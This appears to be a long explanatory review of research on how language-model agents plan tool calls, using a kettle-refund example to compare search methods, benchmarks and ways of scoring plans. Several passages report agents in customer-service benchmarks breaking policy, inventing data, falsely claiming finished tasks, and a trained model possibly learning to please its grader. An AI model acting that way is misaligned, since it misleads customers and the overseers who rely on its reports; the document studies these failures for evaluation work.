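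People supplied the stages, using their knowledge of how data scientists normally work. A coding agent then matched tools to stages, and one of the researchers corrected its mistakes. A person could similarly list five stages for the kettle refund: identify the customer, find the order, check the rules, issue the refund and send a message. But the person would already be doing much of the planning by writing this list.

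The tree searches that Chittepu and colleagues designed also had the advantage over ReAct and LATS of giving the agent a written explanation when a stage failed, such as a warning that some values were still missing. The feedback can't account for the whole improvement, because the version that rewarded only the final result had it too and did worse than ReAct with GPT-4.1-mini.

On six challenges, a more flexible tool helped more than a more elaborate search. GPT-4.1-mini wrote its own code, ran it and revised it up to ten times, and this much simpler approach did better than every search method. The median share of valid runs was 90%, compared with 65% for the hierarchical method, and the median percentile was 32.51, compared with 20.80. However, code gave the agent more options than the 61 tools, and GPT-4.1-mini may have seen solutions to these challenges in training.

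### Going back to the least certain choice

Entropy-Guided Branching tries to make search more efficient by returning only to the choices the model was least certain about. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a plan that describes each step in words. It has to choose a tool for each step and fill in the tool's inputs. The method has two phases.

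In the first phase, the agent goes through the plan once. At each step, it asks the model for ten choices of tool and uses the most popular. It also measures how much the ten choices disagree, using entropy:

*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the votes for tool *i*. Entropy is zero when all ten choices agree and rises as they spread out. For the refund, the votes might be:

| Step in the plan | Votes | Entropy |
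|---|---|---|
| Find the customer | find_customer 10 | 0 |
| Find the customer's orders | list_orders 9, get_order 1 | 0.33 |
| Check that the refund is allowed | get_order 6, search_help 4 | 0.67 |

The second phase begins if the final output does not match the stored correct answer. The agent returns to the step with the highest entropy, switches to another tool that received votes at that step, and repeats all the later steps with the new results. Here it would call search_help at the third step. If that failed, it would go back to the second step. The standard setting allows five runs in total.

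Wei and colleagues tested the method on SLATE, their benchmark of simulated online-shopping tools. They compared it with ReAct, LATS and Reflexion, a method in which the model writes down lessons from a failed attempt before trying again. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Method | Success rate | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.3% | 195 |
| LATS | 36.5% | 620 |
| Reflexion | 44.7% | 766 |
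| Entropy-Guided Branching | 54.0% | 718 |

The researchers limited LATS to 25 nodes per task to match the average cost of their own method. On shorter tasks from another benchmark, with a different model, LATS succeeded more often as they raised the limit to 50.

Taking ten votes per step requires a lot of computation. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the method made 176 requests per task and processed 2.19 million input tokens, about 11 times as many as ReAct. With open models, the method can instead calculate entropy directly from the model's probabilities. This version took 254 seconds per task instead of 1,029, and its success rate was 67.8% compared with 51.3%.

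Uncertainty was a useful but incomplete guide to errors. In tests, Qwen2.5-7B chose a different tool from the stored plan at 51% of the lowest-entropy steps and 93% of the highest-entropy steps. Because most steps had low entropy, more than half of all mismatches were in the lowest group. Some mismatches may have been harmless, since different tools can do the same job. But when a model is confidently wrong, the votes may contain no alternative to try.

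### What would detect a wrong answer in real use?

The second phase depends on a comparison with the correct answer, which an agent in a real shop would not have. Without that comparison, the agent would have no reason to start a second run. When Wei and colleagues allowed only one run, the success rate was 32%, slightly above ReAct's 29.3%. With up to ten runs, it was 60%, so almost all of the gain over ReAct depended on detecting failure. Reflexion is a fairer comparison because it also had repeated attempts and feedback on whether they succeeded. The lead over Reflexion was 9.3 percentage points.

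Some kinds of work do provide such a signal. A programmer can run tests on new code, and an accountant can check that the figures balance. For the refund, a program could check that the shop's records show one payment of $40 for order O-5530, but whoever wrote that check would need to know the right order and amount, which the agent is still trying to work out. A general rule, such as "a refund must not exceed the price paid", would catch only some mistakes. The customer's reply might reveal others, but only after the shop has acted.

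An imperfect checker could still help. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being right and the agent can make five attempts. With a perfect checker, it would end with a correct answer on 83% of tasks. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, that falls to 64%, and another 30% of tasks end with an accepted wrong answer. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so extra attempts would probably help less than this.

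Using another language model as the checker brings back the problem that Qian and colleagues measured. The checker's errors may be systematic, and if so, a longer search gives it more chances to accept a plausible wrong answer.

### Predicting what a tool will do

*Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) trains a model to predict the results of tool calls so that the agent doesn't need to make trial calls while it is working. The model takes the request, a tool's description and the history so far, and predicts the tool's response, how useful it will be, how likely the call is to fail and roughly how long it will take. A tree search then uses these predictions to choose a tool.

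In one example, a user uploads a film poster and asks who the director is. The search method chooses a tool that accepts images. A text search for directors seems to match the question more closely, but the model predicts that it would return an error because it requires the film's title. This prediction partly substitutes for a tool contract, but it is an estimate for one call rather than a rule that a program can check.

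Wu and colleagues tested the system on ToolBench, a collection of 47,000 programming interfaces that is different from the benchmark of the same name used for ToolChain\*. The system completed 77.4% of tasks, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier system. A separate test on 1,000 requests that needed one tool showed that the benefit came from allowing for calls that might fail. When the search assumed that every call would succeed, its success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, and the share of chosen tools that produced errors rose from 4.1% to 28.3%.

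The system still relies on trial calls, but they happen before anyone uses it. To create training data, the researchers had a language model invent inputs, ran the tools on them in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and recorded the results. Invented inputs work well for discovering that a tool requires a title, but they are less likely to reveal that a shop refuses refunds on unpaid orders, because that depends on the state of a real order.

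### Drafting the whole set of tools

An ordinary language model writes a plan from left to right, so its first choice of tool influences all the later ones. Li and Zhang (2026) call this early commitment in *DiG-Plan*. They instead use a diffusion language model to propose a set of tools. It starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the whole draft as context. An ordinary language model then works out which tools depend on which, and a small scoring program can choose among several drafts.

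To isolate the effect of the generation method, Li and Zhang trained two tiny models of the same size to choose the right tools from a list of 23. One filled in blanks and the other wrote from left to right. Each produced ten answers. Together, the fill-in-the-blank model's answers included 94% of the correct tools, compared with 32% for the left-to-right model.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The results label the left-to-right model "greedy", which normally means it always picks the most likely option. Its best answer out of ten also scored exactly the same as its first, which suggests it gave the same answer ten times.

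The gap was much smaller with full-sized models on TaskBench, a benchmark of requests that need one or more tools. On requests that needed several tools, ten drafts from the diffusion model Dream included 76% of the correct tools, compared with 73% for an ordinary model. Dream's drafts also contained fewer irrelevant tools. With one draft per request across all 501 tasks, Dream's F1 score for choosing tools was 0.729, compared with 0.661 for the ordinary model. Another diffusion model, LLaDA2, did worse than the ordinary model on the tasks that needed several tools.

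Finding the dependencies was harder than choosing the tools. Even with Dream, the system found only 27% of the correct dependencies. Li and Zhang compared each draft with a single stored answer and did not run any tools, so the scores don't show how many plans would have worked.

### Training a planner on reference plans

The third approach moves most of the effort into training. *PEARL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write a complete plan before any tool runs. A second model then carries out the plan. During training, the planner earns a reward of 1/*m* for each tool that matches the reference plan in the same position, where *m* is the number of steps in the reference plan. Extra steps at the end earn nothing.

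This reward is simple to calculate, but it can give good plans low scores. If the reference plan is the five-call refund and the planner adds a harmless search_help call at the beginning, every later tool is one position too late and the plan scores zero. If the same call comes after the first three steps, the plan scores 0.6.

PEARL also tests each tool before use, trying different inputs for up to ten rounds and keeping examples of calls that worked. On ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that take about four tool calls to answer, PEARL succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o and 9.8% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 55.5% when it carried out PEARL's plans instead of its own.

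Removing either part of PEARL's method lowered its success rate, to 23.4% without the reward for matching reference plans and to 33.9% without the trial calls. Removing the trial calls also raised the share of calls that produced errors from 3.8% to 24.1%.

### How much of the gain comes from search?

Several of these studies removed or added one part of a method at a time, which helps separate the effect of search from that of task knowledge. The figures in each row are success rates or shares of valid runs, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

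| What the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with a final reward, instead of ReAct (GPT-4.1-mini) | 30% | 10% |
| Rewards for completing stages, in the same tree search | 10% | 70% |
| Restricted tools at each stage, in Hierarchical MCTS | 30% | 80% |
| Past plans in the estimate of remaining cost, in ToolChain\* | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Up to nine more runs after a wrong answer, in Entropy-Guided Branching | 32% | 60% |
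| Predictions of whether a call will succeed, in Lookahead-R | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Rewards for matching reference plans, in PEARL | 23.4% | 56.5% |
| Trial calls before use, in PEARL | 33.9% | 56.5% |

Only the first row adds search with little extra knowledge, and its result got worse. The same change was more useful with GPT-4o, where the share of valid runs stayed at 60% but the median leaderboard percentile rose from 0.58 to 7.12. Search can therefore help a model that already proposes calls fairly well and has some way to recognize success.

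In the other rows, the researchers added information about what the stages are, which tools belong to each, what earlier plans looked like, whether the answer is wrong, or what happens when a tool runs. A classical planner gets similar information from preconditions, effects and a formal goal.

Information about stages and restricted tools may be useful only when combined with search. Chittepu and colleagues did not test ReAct with the same stages and restricted tools, so their results don't show how much the hierarchical search added. Cao and Liu's experiment with business software suggests that such information can help by itself, since workflow descriptions and a fixed set of tools raised success rates without tree search.

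### Calls that cannot be undone

Zhou and colleagues point out that tree search normally needs a way to undo earlier steps. They argue that many language tasks meet this requirement easily, because a program can return to any point by giving the model the earlier text again. This restores the model's input, but it doesn't reverse anything a tool has done.

This difference could cost the shop money in the kettle refund. Suppose LATS is ready to issue the refund and proposes $40, $52 and $12. It executes each proposal to see the result, so unless the software blocks the later payments, the customer receives $104 before the search has chosen a branch. Entropy-Guided Branching makes one call at a time but has a similar problem. If the first run pays the wrong amount, the second run starts after that payment has gone through.

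The benchmarks avoid this difficulty. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, each branch keeps its own copies of the data, and in SLATE, a simulator gives the same response whenever the agent repeats a call. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real systems would need other ways to go back. They suggest checkpoints, which save the state of a system so that a program can restore it later; rollbacks, which reverse a set of changes; and idempotent tools, which have the same effect whether the agent calls them once or several times with the same request.

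None of these fully solves the shop's problem. An idempotent refund tool would prevent a second payment for the same request, but it would not correct a first payment of the wrong amount. The shop could restore its own database from a checkpoint, but it couldn't take back a message a customer had already read. It could also let the agent practice on a copy of its software. The copy would have to enforce the same rules as the real system and include realistic substitutes for outside services, such as the payment company.

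The agent can search more safely if it separates looking things up from acting. Four of its six tools only retrieve information: find_customer, list_orders, get_order and search_help. It can try several branches with these and compare the results, using little more than time and tokens. It would then call issue_refund once, after settling on the order and the amount, and send_message only after confirming the payment. Someone must label the tools correctly for this to work, since it may not be clear from a tool's name that the tool changes something.

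The separation also limits what search can discover. If a rule appears only when issue_refund rejects a request, lookups won't reveal it. The agent could attempt the refund to find out, but it can't know beforehand that the software will reject it. It could instead predict the result, as Lookahead-R does, but then it might make a payment because of a mistaken prediction.

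## How can a tool plan be scored when many different plans are valid?

In Blocksworld, a program can recognize any correct plan, including a new one, because it has the complete rules. No such program exists for the kettle refund, so benchmark designers compare the agent's calls with a stored plan, inspect the records the agent leaves behind, check a list of constraints, or ask a language model to judge the result. These four methods can give different results for the same refund.

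### What does a validator certify?

VAL, the validator that Corrêa and colleagues used, applies the rules in the PDDL files to each action in turn and then checks the goal, so it needs no stored answer. A pass certifies that the plan works under those rules. If the rules are wrong, VAL can be wrong in either direction:

| Mistake in an action's rules | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Missing precondition | VAL accepts a plan that fails in reality |
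| Unnecessary precondition | VAL rejects a plan that works |
| Missing fact that becomes true | VAL rejects a plan that works |
| Missing fact that becomes false | VAL accepts a plan that fails in reality |

This assumes that preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. For example, if the rules omit that a refunded order is no longer refundable, VAL will accept a second refund.

With only the schema for issue_refund, VAL would accept a refund of any order and could not confirm that the customer had received the money. A benchmark can avoid this problem by basing its tools on a PDDL model that the planner can't see, but a real shop has no such model.

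### Three refunds to score

Suppose the shop's handbook requires the agent to look up the order and the current refund rules before issuing a refund. The kettle arrived ten days ago, so it qualifies. The stored reference plan has six calls: find_customer, list_orders, get_order for O-5530, search_help for the refund rules, issue_refund for $40, and send_message. Three agents handle the request:

- The reference refund makes exactly these calls.
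- The reordered refund starts with search_help and looks up the lamp order, O-5512, before the kettle order. It has seven calls and follows every rule.
- The unchecked refund skips get_order and search_help. The agent guesses that the kettle is in O-5530 and takes the $40 price from the customer's message. Both happen to be right, but the handbook forbids the refund at that point.

All three agents pay the customer $40 and send the same message.

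| Scoring method | Reference refund | Reordered refund | Unchecked refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference plan | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Final-state check | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Constraint check | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the list includes the lookup rule |
| Model judge that reads only the request and final message | Same evidence | Same evidence | Same evidence |
| Model judge that reads every step | Probably pass | Probably pass, but it may object to the extra call | Probably fail |

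Only the constraint check is certain to get all three right, provided its list of constraints is complete. A false positive is a bad plan that passes, and a false negative is a good plan that fails.

### Matching a reference plan

Exact matching is simple, but it rejects every valid alternative. Partial credit softens this without removing the problem. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, score plans with a program that compares them with a stored sequence of calls on four measures. One of them, sequence accuracy, is the number of positions where the tool names match, divided by the length of the stored plan. Here are the scores for two of the refunds:

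| Measure | Reordered refund | Unchecked refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection: penalizes missing and unexpected tools | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Parameter structure: compares the names of the inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sequence accuracy: compares tools position by position | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Coverage: share of the expected tools that appear | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On sequence accuracy, the forbidden refund beats the correct one. As with PEARL's training reward, calls in the wrong position earn nothing.

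Typical false negatives are therefore valid plans that use different tools or a different order, while typical false positives use the right tools with the wrong values. This program compares the names of inputs but not their values, so a $4,000 refund would score as well as a $40 one. Comparing values would catch that error but would also fail an agent that gave the reason as "broken on arrival" instead of "arrived broken".

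To test the program, a human annotator reviewed 120 hard records and agreed with 92.7% of its scores. Agreement was lower on parameter structure, at 82.5%, because the program penalized extra inputs that the tool's schema allowed.

### Checking the final state

A final-state check compares the shop's records at the end of the task with the expected ones. It accepts calls in any order and any number of harmless extra calls, so it suits tasks with many valid plans. *τ*-bench, a customer-service benchmark, mainly uses this check to score agents.

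One kind of false positive occurs when the right outcome is no change to the database. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should check the booking and refuse. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of *τ*-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

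The unchecked refund is another kind of false positive, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a corrupt success. They had GPT-5 review *τ*-bench runs for violations such as breaking policy, misstating it, inventing data or ignoring the customer's wishes. Here are the results for the retail tasks:

| Model | Success rate | Success without violations |
|---|---|---|
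| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Across the retail and airline tasks, 27% to 78% of successes contained a violation, depending on the model. Counting violations also changes the ranking, since Mistral Large 3 scores above Kimi K2 Thinking on the ordinary score but below it when violations count. Forbidden actions were a minority of the violations. In the airline tasks, actions that broke policy made up 24% to 35% of each model's errors, and many of the other errors were false statements to the customer.

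Final-state checks are better at detecting what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. For example, if an agent tells a customer that it issued a refund but it didn't, the check will find no refund in the records.

False negatives occur when more than one final state is acceptable. If the customer agrees to store credit, the agent will fail a check that expects a card refund. Cao and colleagues found *τ*-bench tasks that omitted legitimate alternatives like this. In some, the alternative met a written criterion but failed the database check.

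### How SLATE scores a plan

SLATE, the benchmark on which Wei and colleagues tested Entropy-Guided Branching, scores plans using both a stored solution and a check on the final results. Claude 3.7 generated the requests, the plans, the tools and the result of each call, and the researchers then corrected the data by hand. The plans use 253 of the 1,000 tools. A simulator looks up each call in a table instead of running a working tool.

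In one task, a seller wants to set up a summer discount on a water bottle. The first call takes the bottle's stock code and returns a product identifier. The second uses that identifier to create the promotion, and later calls create a discount code, check the promotion and activate it. The simulator stores a result for each of these calls and can recognize the same inputs in another format, such as a date with the month first. For any other call, it returns a default reply with no useful information.

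An attempt succeeds if its final results exactly match the stored ones, even if the agent made mistakes along the way. Wei and colleagues present this as a way to accept different valid trajectories. It tolerates extra calls, because a useless reply does no harm, but a different route is harder to complete. If the agent searches for the bottle by name, the table may have no result for that search. The agent then lacks the identifier, so its call to create the promotion won't match either. Failing the attempt would be a false negative, since the same search would work in a real shop.

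Still, many successful attempts departed from the stored tools. With the best version of the method, Qwen2.5-7B completed about two-thirds of the tasks, although it chose the stored tool at only 36.4% of the steps that needed one. Wei and colleagues examined 68 failed plans that branching had corrected and found that 35 of the corrections used a different tool with an equivalent output. They do not explain how a tool outside the stored solution could produce an equivalent output. The matching program may treat similar tools as the same, or the step may not have affected the final result. PlanBench-XL avoids this uncertainty by listing every valid solution that contains no unnecessary tools, which is possible because its structure is simple.

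SLATE gives the agent the plan in words, with steps such as "Retrieve product details" and "Create promo code", so it tests how well the agent carries out a plan. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether the agent could have written one.

Much of the difficulty seems to be learning what the tools do. When agents using ReAct had access to records from 50 other SLATE tasks, their success rate rose from 29.3% to 86.3%. The wording of the plan also affects success. On another benchmark, Entropy-Guided Branching's success rate fell from 79.7% to 72.0% when the researchers made about a tenth of the tool steps vaguer, for instance by changing "Search for files matching pattern" to "Find relevant files".

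### Checking explicit constraints

A constraint check accepts any plan that satisfies every rule on a list. It resembles VAL with an incomplete set of preconditions. It typically errs by accepting a plan that breaks an unwritten rule (a false positive) or rejecting a good plan that breaks an overly strict rule (a false negative).

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with seven tools, then copied correct runs and inserted one mistake into each copy, producing 50 examples of each of six kinds of mistake. A program with eight rules caught every example of four kinds, including refunds without an eligibility check. It missed every example of the other two, which were looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, and adding an invented promise to the final message.

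Mohammadi then tried a rule requiring the tools to appear in a fixed order. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent hadn't read the policy. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original eight rules had passed.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses constraints on a larger scale. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. In the travel tasks, an agent uses nine tools to search a database averaging 7,708 records, then writes an itinerary timed to the minute. Some constraints are in the request, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine. The agent has to discover others, such as a museum that is closed that day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four.

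A program checks the itinerary on 21 points in eight groups, including opening hours, travel times and correct addition of costs. It also checks whether the itinerary meets the traveler's own requests. Any itinerary that passes all the checks counts as fully correct. Before these checks, a language model converts the itinerary into a fixed format, and an error in that conversion could make a good plan fail.

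The shopping tasks are closer to reference matching. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each database so that only one cart was optimal, and an agent succeeds only if its cart contains exactly those products. This is fair when the request has a single best answer, but a cart that meets every requirement and costs slightly more gets no credit. The scoring rules compare products and include nothing about coupons, so an agent that picks the right products but forgets a coupon might still pass.

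The table shows results for some of the models, which Zhang and colleagues tested in January 2026. Newer models may do better.

| Model | Travel: average score on the eight groups | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right products found | Shopping: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 35.0% | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 22.7% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 18.9% | 80.4% | 44.2% |
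| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 5.9% | 80.6% | 51.7% |

GPT-5.2 passed most of the checks but completed only 35% of the travel tasks. If it had an independent 88.5% chance of passing each of the eight groups of checks, it would pass all eight 38% of the time. It met all the traveler's requests in 83.3% of cases, and including that requirement would lower the expected share of fully correct plans to 31%, close to the actual result. Partial scores can therefore make an agent's plans look much closer to usable than they are.

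### How reliable is a language model as the judge?

A model judge can assess plans that no one anticipated and read rules written in ordinary language. When it errs, it typically accepts a plan that reads well but contains a hidden mistake, or rejects a valid but unusual plan.

Mohammadi's refund desk measures both directly, because the researcher knows where each mistake is. Of the 300 mistakes, 200 left the final message to the customer unchanged. One judge, Qwen2.5 14B, read only the request and that message. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of mistake, which looks like partial success. But it could not have detected anything, because it had the same evidence for the faulty run as for the correct one. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring detection as

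(share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of matching correct runs flagged).

The result was zero for these mistakes. When the same model was told to read and check every step, it flagged all 200 mistakes and none of the 100 correct runs.

Even then, the judge rarely detected invented promises in the final message. Mohammadi tested four such sentences. The judge detected an offer of a voucher in all eight cases, but detected the other three sentences in only one of 42 cases. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It could not distinguish faulty runs from good ones, but its F1 score was 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty.

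Inserted mistakes were also easier to detect than natural ones. When Qwen2.5 14B acted as the agent for 60 runs, the rule checker found problems in 13, and the judge that read every step flagged only six of those. The judge also flagged four runs that the rule checker had passed, all containing a repeated call. A judge like this might reject the reordered refund for its second get_order call. Both judges are small, older models, and a stronger one may do better, but no model can detect a skipped check from a message that is the same whether or not the check was made.

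Verma and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against their scoring program. On hard tasks without a reference plan, the judges' alignment with the program ranged from 69% to 85%, depending mostly on which model wrote the plans. For plans by any one model, the six judges differed by no more than five percentage points.

These figures overstate the judges' ability to tell good plans from bad ones. A judge that gave every plan full marks would reach 80% alignment on plans with an average score of 80%. The instructions also told judges without a reference to give full marks by default. The program scores each plan by matching it to a stored one, so a judge loses alignment when it rightly accepts a different order.

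GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program less when they could see the reference plan. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the reference too closely, but their follow-up test makes this doubtful. On hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment was 78.9% whether it saw the right reference or one from an unrelated task. If it had been comparing each plan closely with the reference, the unrelated one should have made almost every plan look wrong.

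High agreement can also be misleading when most verdicts are the same. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model judge with a rule-based check of whether answers had support in the tool results. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but the judge accepted only 6.4% of answers and the rule-based check 20.9%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.09. The figures imply that both accepted about 2.5% of answers, and that the judge accepted about 4% that the rule-based check rejected.

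Cao and colleagues gave their judge more information, including the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript. They examined all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. The judge was therefore usually right when it marked a success as corrupt, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

### Scheduling and efficiency in TPS-Bench

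A correct plan can still be slow or expensive. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents schedule their calls in 200 tasks with 141 tools. Each task combines several subtasks, such as checking the weather and finding a recipe. An agent can run independent calls at the same time, but it has to wait when one call needs the result of another. The easy tasks have up to five subtasks, and the hard ones have up to 50, with dependencies between them.

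These tasks have no standard answers, so Gemini 2.5 Flash divides each one into subtasks and judges how many the agent completed. Its completion scores correlated with human scores at 0.84. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge could consistently score too high and still correlate well with humans. Gemini also decides the number of subtasks, and its counts correlated less closely with human counts, at 0.76.

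Here are results for the hard tasks. They date from November 2025, and all the models are now old.

| Model | Subtasks completed | Turns | Seconds | Cost per attempt | Cost divided by completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.7% | 35.0 | 218 | 1.13¢ | 1.75¢ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.0% | 6.0 | 343 | 0.67¢ | 1.08¢ |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7% | 3.1 | 226 | 0.55¢ | 0.97¢ |
| Kimi K2 | 52.3% | 19.7 | 217 | 0.65¢ | 1.24¢ |
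| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 2.5 | 77 | 6.22¢ | 13.80¢ |

GLM-4.5 mostly made one call at a time and completed the most subtasks. GPT-4o ran many calls in parallel and finished in about a third of the time, but completed fewer. QwQ-32B often called tools in parallel even when one needed another's output, and completed 29%. Making GLM-4.5 work strictly in sequence raised its completion rate from 63.1% to 71.8%, so some of its parallel calls had probably been mistakes.

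Xu and colleagues call the last column "cost-of-pass", but it doesn't measure the cost of finishing a task, because the completion rate counts subtasks. An agent that completes half the subtasks in every task has a 50% completion rate without finishing any.

They also trained the small Qwen3-1.7B to schedule better, using 597 samples according to the 2026 version of the paper. Its completion rate on the hard tasks rose from 26.8% to 33.1%, and its average time fell from 42 to 36 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so Qwen may partly have learned to produce output that Gemini scores highly.

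### Reporting success, cost and extra steps separately

A benchmark can separately report how often the agent achieved the right outcome and how often it did so without breaking a rule. Repeated attempts at each task also help measure reliability. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of retail attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 58% of tasks. It succeeded in all four without breaking a rule on only 24% of tasks.

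An evaluation should count the resources used in every attempt, including failures. Different measures of resource use don't always rise together. GPT-5 took about four times as long as the other two models on the retail tasks, yet it made the fewest redundant calls according to the judge. In *DeepPlanning*, GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per travel task and had the best score. Many of those calls may therefore have been useful checks.

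Extra steps are worth counting only in successful plans. If the tools run on a resettable copy of the shop, a program can remove one call, replay the rest and see whether the plan still succeeds and follows the rules. If it does, the program should leave that call out when it tests the next one. Otherwise, if an agent has looked up the refund rules twice, the program will count both calls as unnecessary, even though the agent needed one of them.

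For the three refunds, a separate report would look like this:

| | Reference refund | Reordered refund | Unchecked refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount refunded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules followed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool calls | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Removable calls | 0 | 1 | Not counted |

The plan that issues the refund without the required lookups makes the fewest calls, so it would rank first under a single score that combined a final-state check with the number of calls.

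## Does skill at Blocksworld carry over to acting through tools?

The refund agent has open inputs and unstated rules, and it also makes one call at a time instead of writing out a whole plan. To measure the effect of this difference in interface, researchers have had models act through tools in closed domains such as Blocksworld. In the most careful of these tests, the models that planned best also acted best, but every model solved fewer tasks when acting through tools than when writing out a plan. In another test, with a more forgiving interface, acting through tools made almost no difference.

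### The same tasks, planned and acted

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in five domains for *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. Three of the domains are classical: Blocksworld, Logistics, and Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The two new ones involve assigning internet traffic to servers and assigning hospital patients to beds. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two impossible ones. The shortest solutions range from two to 63 actions.

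Every task has a PDDL model that the language models never see, but they can read a full description of the rules in English. In the planning version, a language model receives the description and writes a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the acting version, an agent has nine tools. Seven look up information such as the rules or the current state, one carries out an action, and one ends the attempt. The validator VAL checks every action against the PDDL model in both versions.

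In one task, two servers can each handle three streams of traffic. Stream 1 is on server A, stream 2 is on server B, and stream 3 is unassigned. The goal is to have all three streams on A and B switched off. GPT-4o solved this in four actions: it removed stream 2 from B, assigned it to A, assigned stream 3 to A and switched B off. If an agent tries to switch B off at the start, the whole attempt fails and ends there, because B is still carrying traffic. If a call names a nonexistent stream, it only returns an error and the agent can continue.

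The researchers tested four models with six ways of prompting for a plan and three agent designs, which made 1,800 attempts in all. These are the success rates on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model | Whole plan, asked for directly | Whole plan, best prompt | Acting, best agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
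| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o's fall from 78% to 40% as an agent probably overstates the effect of the interface, because it reached 78% with a prompt that had it reason about the whole task before writing a plan. Without that prompt it scored 57.5%, 17.5 percentage points above its score as an agent.

Success fell most in Blocksworld, from 30% to 7% across all models and methods. In Gripper, where long plans repeat a simple pattern, it fell from 46% to 38%.

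More elaborate methods didn't help. Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial plans and has the model score them, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. Adding a critic or a memory of past errors to the agents never beat plain ReAct. But the study had only 40 solvable tasks, with one attempt at each, so it could detect only large differences between methods.

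### Why acting should never be harder

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given enough calls, an agent can always do at least as well as a model that writes a whole plan. The proof describes an agent that copies the planner:

1. It makes four lookup calls, which return the goal, the objects, the rules and the current state.
2. It works out a complete plan from this information, exactly as the planner would.
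3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and ends the attempt.

Only the agent's actions change the world, and each action has a fixed result, so a valid plan stays valid when the agent carries it out. A plan of *n* actions takes 4 + *n* + 1 calls. The limit for a solvable task is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is larger. The server task needs nine of its 20 calls, and the longest task needs 68 of its 189. Every successful plan in the study would have fitted within the limit.

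The proof shows that such an agent exists, but the agents in the study may not have behaved like it. The proof also depends on the lookup calls returning everything that matters. In the kettle refund, lookups could miss a pending payment or a colleague's later change.

### Why did the agents do worse?

The agents rarely checked the current state before acting. They averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks per attempt, although the instructions recommended checking when unsure. Inapplicable actions ended about two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks and caused 84% of the failures.

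Rare checking explains why the agents gained nothing from their tools, but not why they did worse than models without tools. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to early actions before they had a complete plan. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by having an agent write its plan first.

The agents' instructions may have contributed, since they required one action at a time and did not ask for a plan. After each successful action, the tool returned only a confirmation, so an agent that didn't request the new state had to work it out. The wording of the tasks also differed. In the server task, the planners' description specifies which server should end up with all the traffic, whereas the agents' overview asks for one server "if possible". An agent could still infer which server, because the other one has to be off.

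The critic was a second prompt to the same model, which could reject an action before the agent carried it out. It barely changed the share of attempts that ended with an inapplicable action, which was 66% with the critic and 67% without it. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't check the state, so it had no new evidence. Its rejections also used up calls, and 15% of attempts ran out of them. The researchers instead recommend a validator that blocks inapplicable actions. They didn't give their agents one, so the study can't show whether the agents would have recovered from a blocked action.

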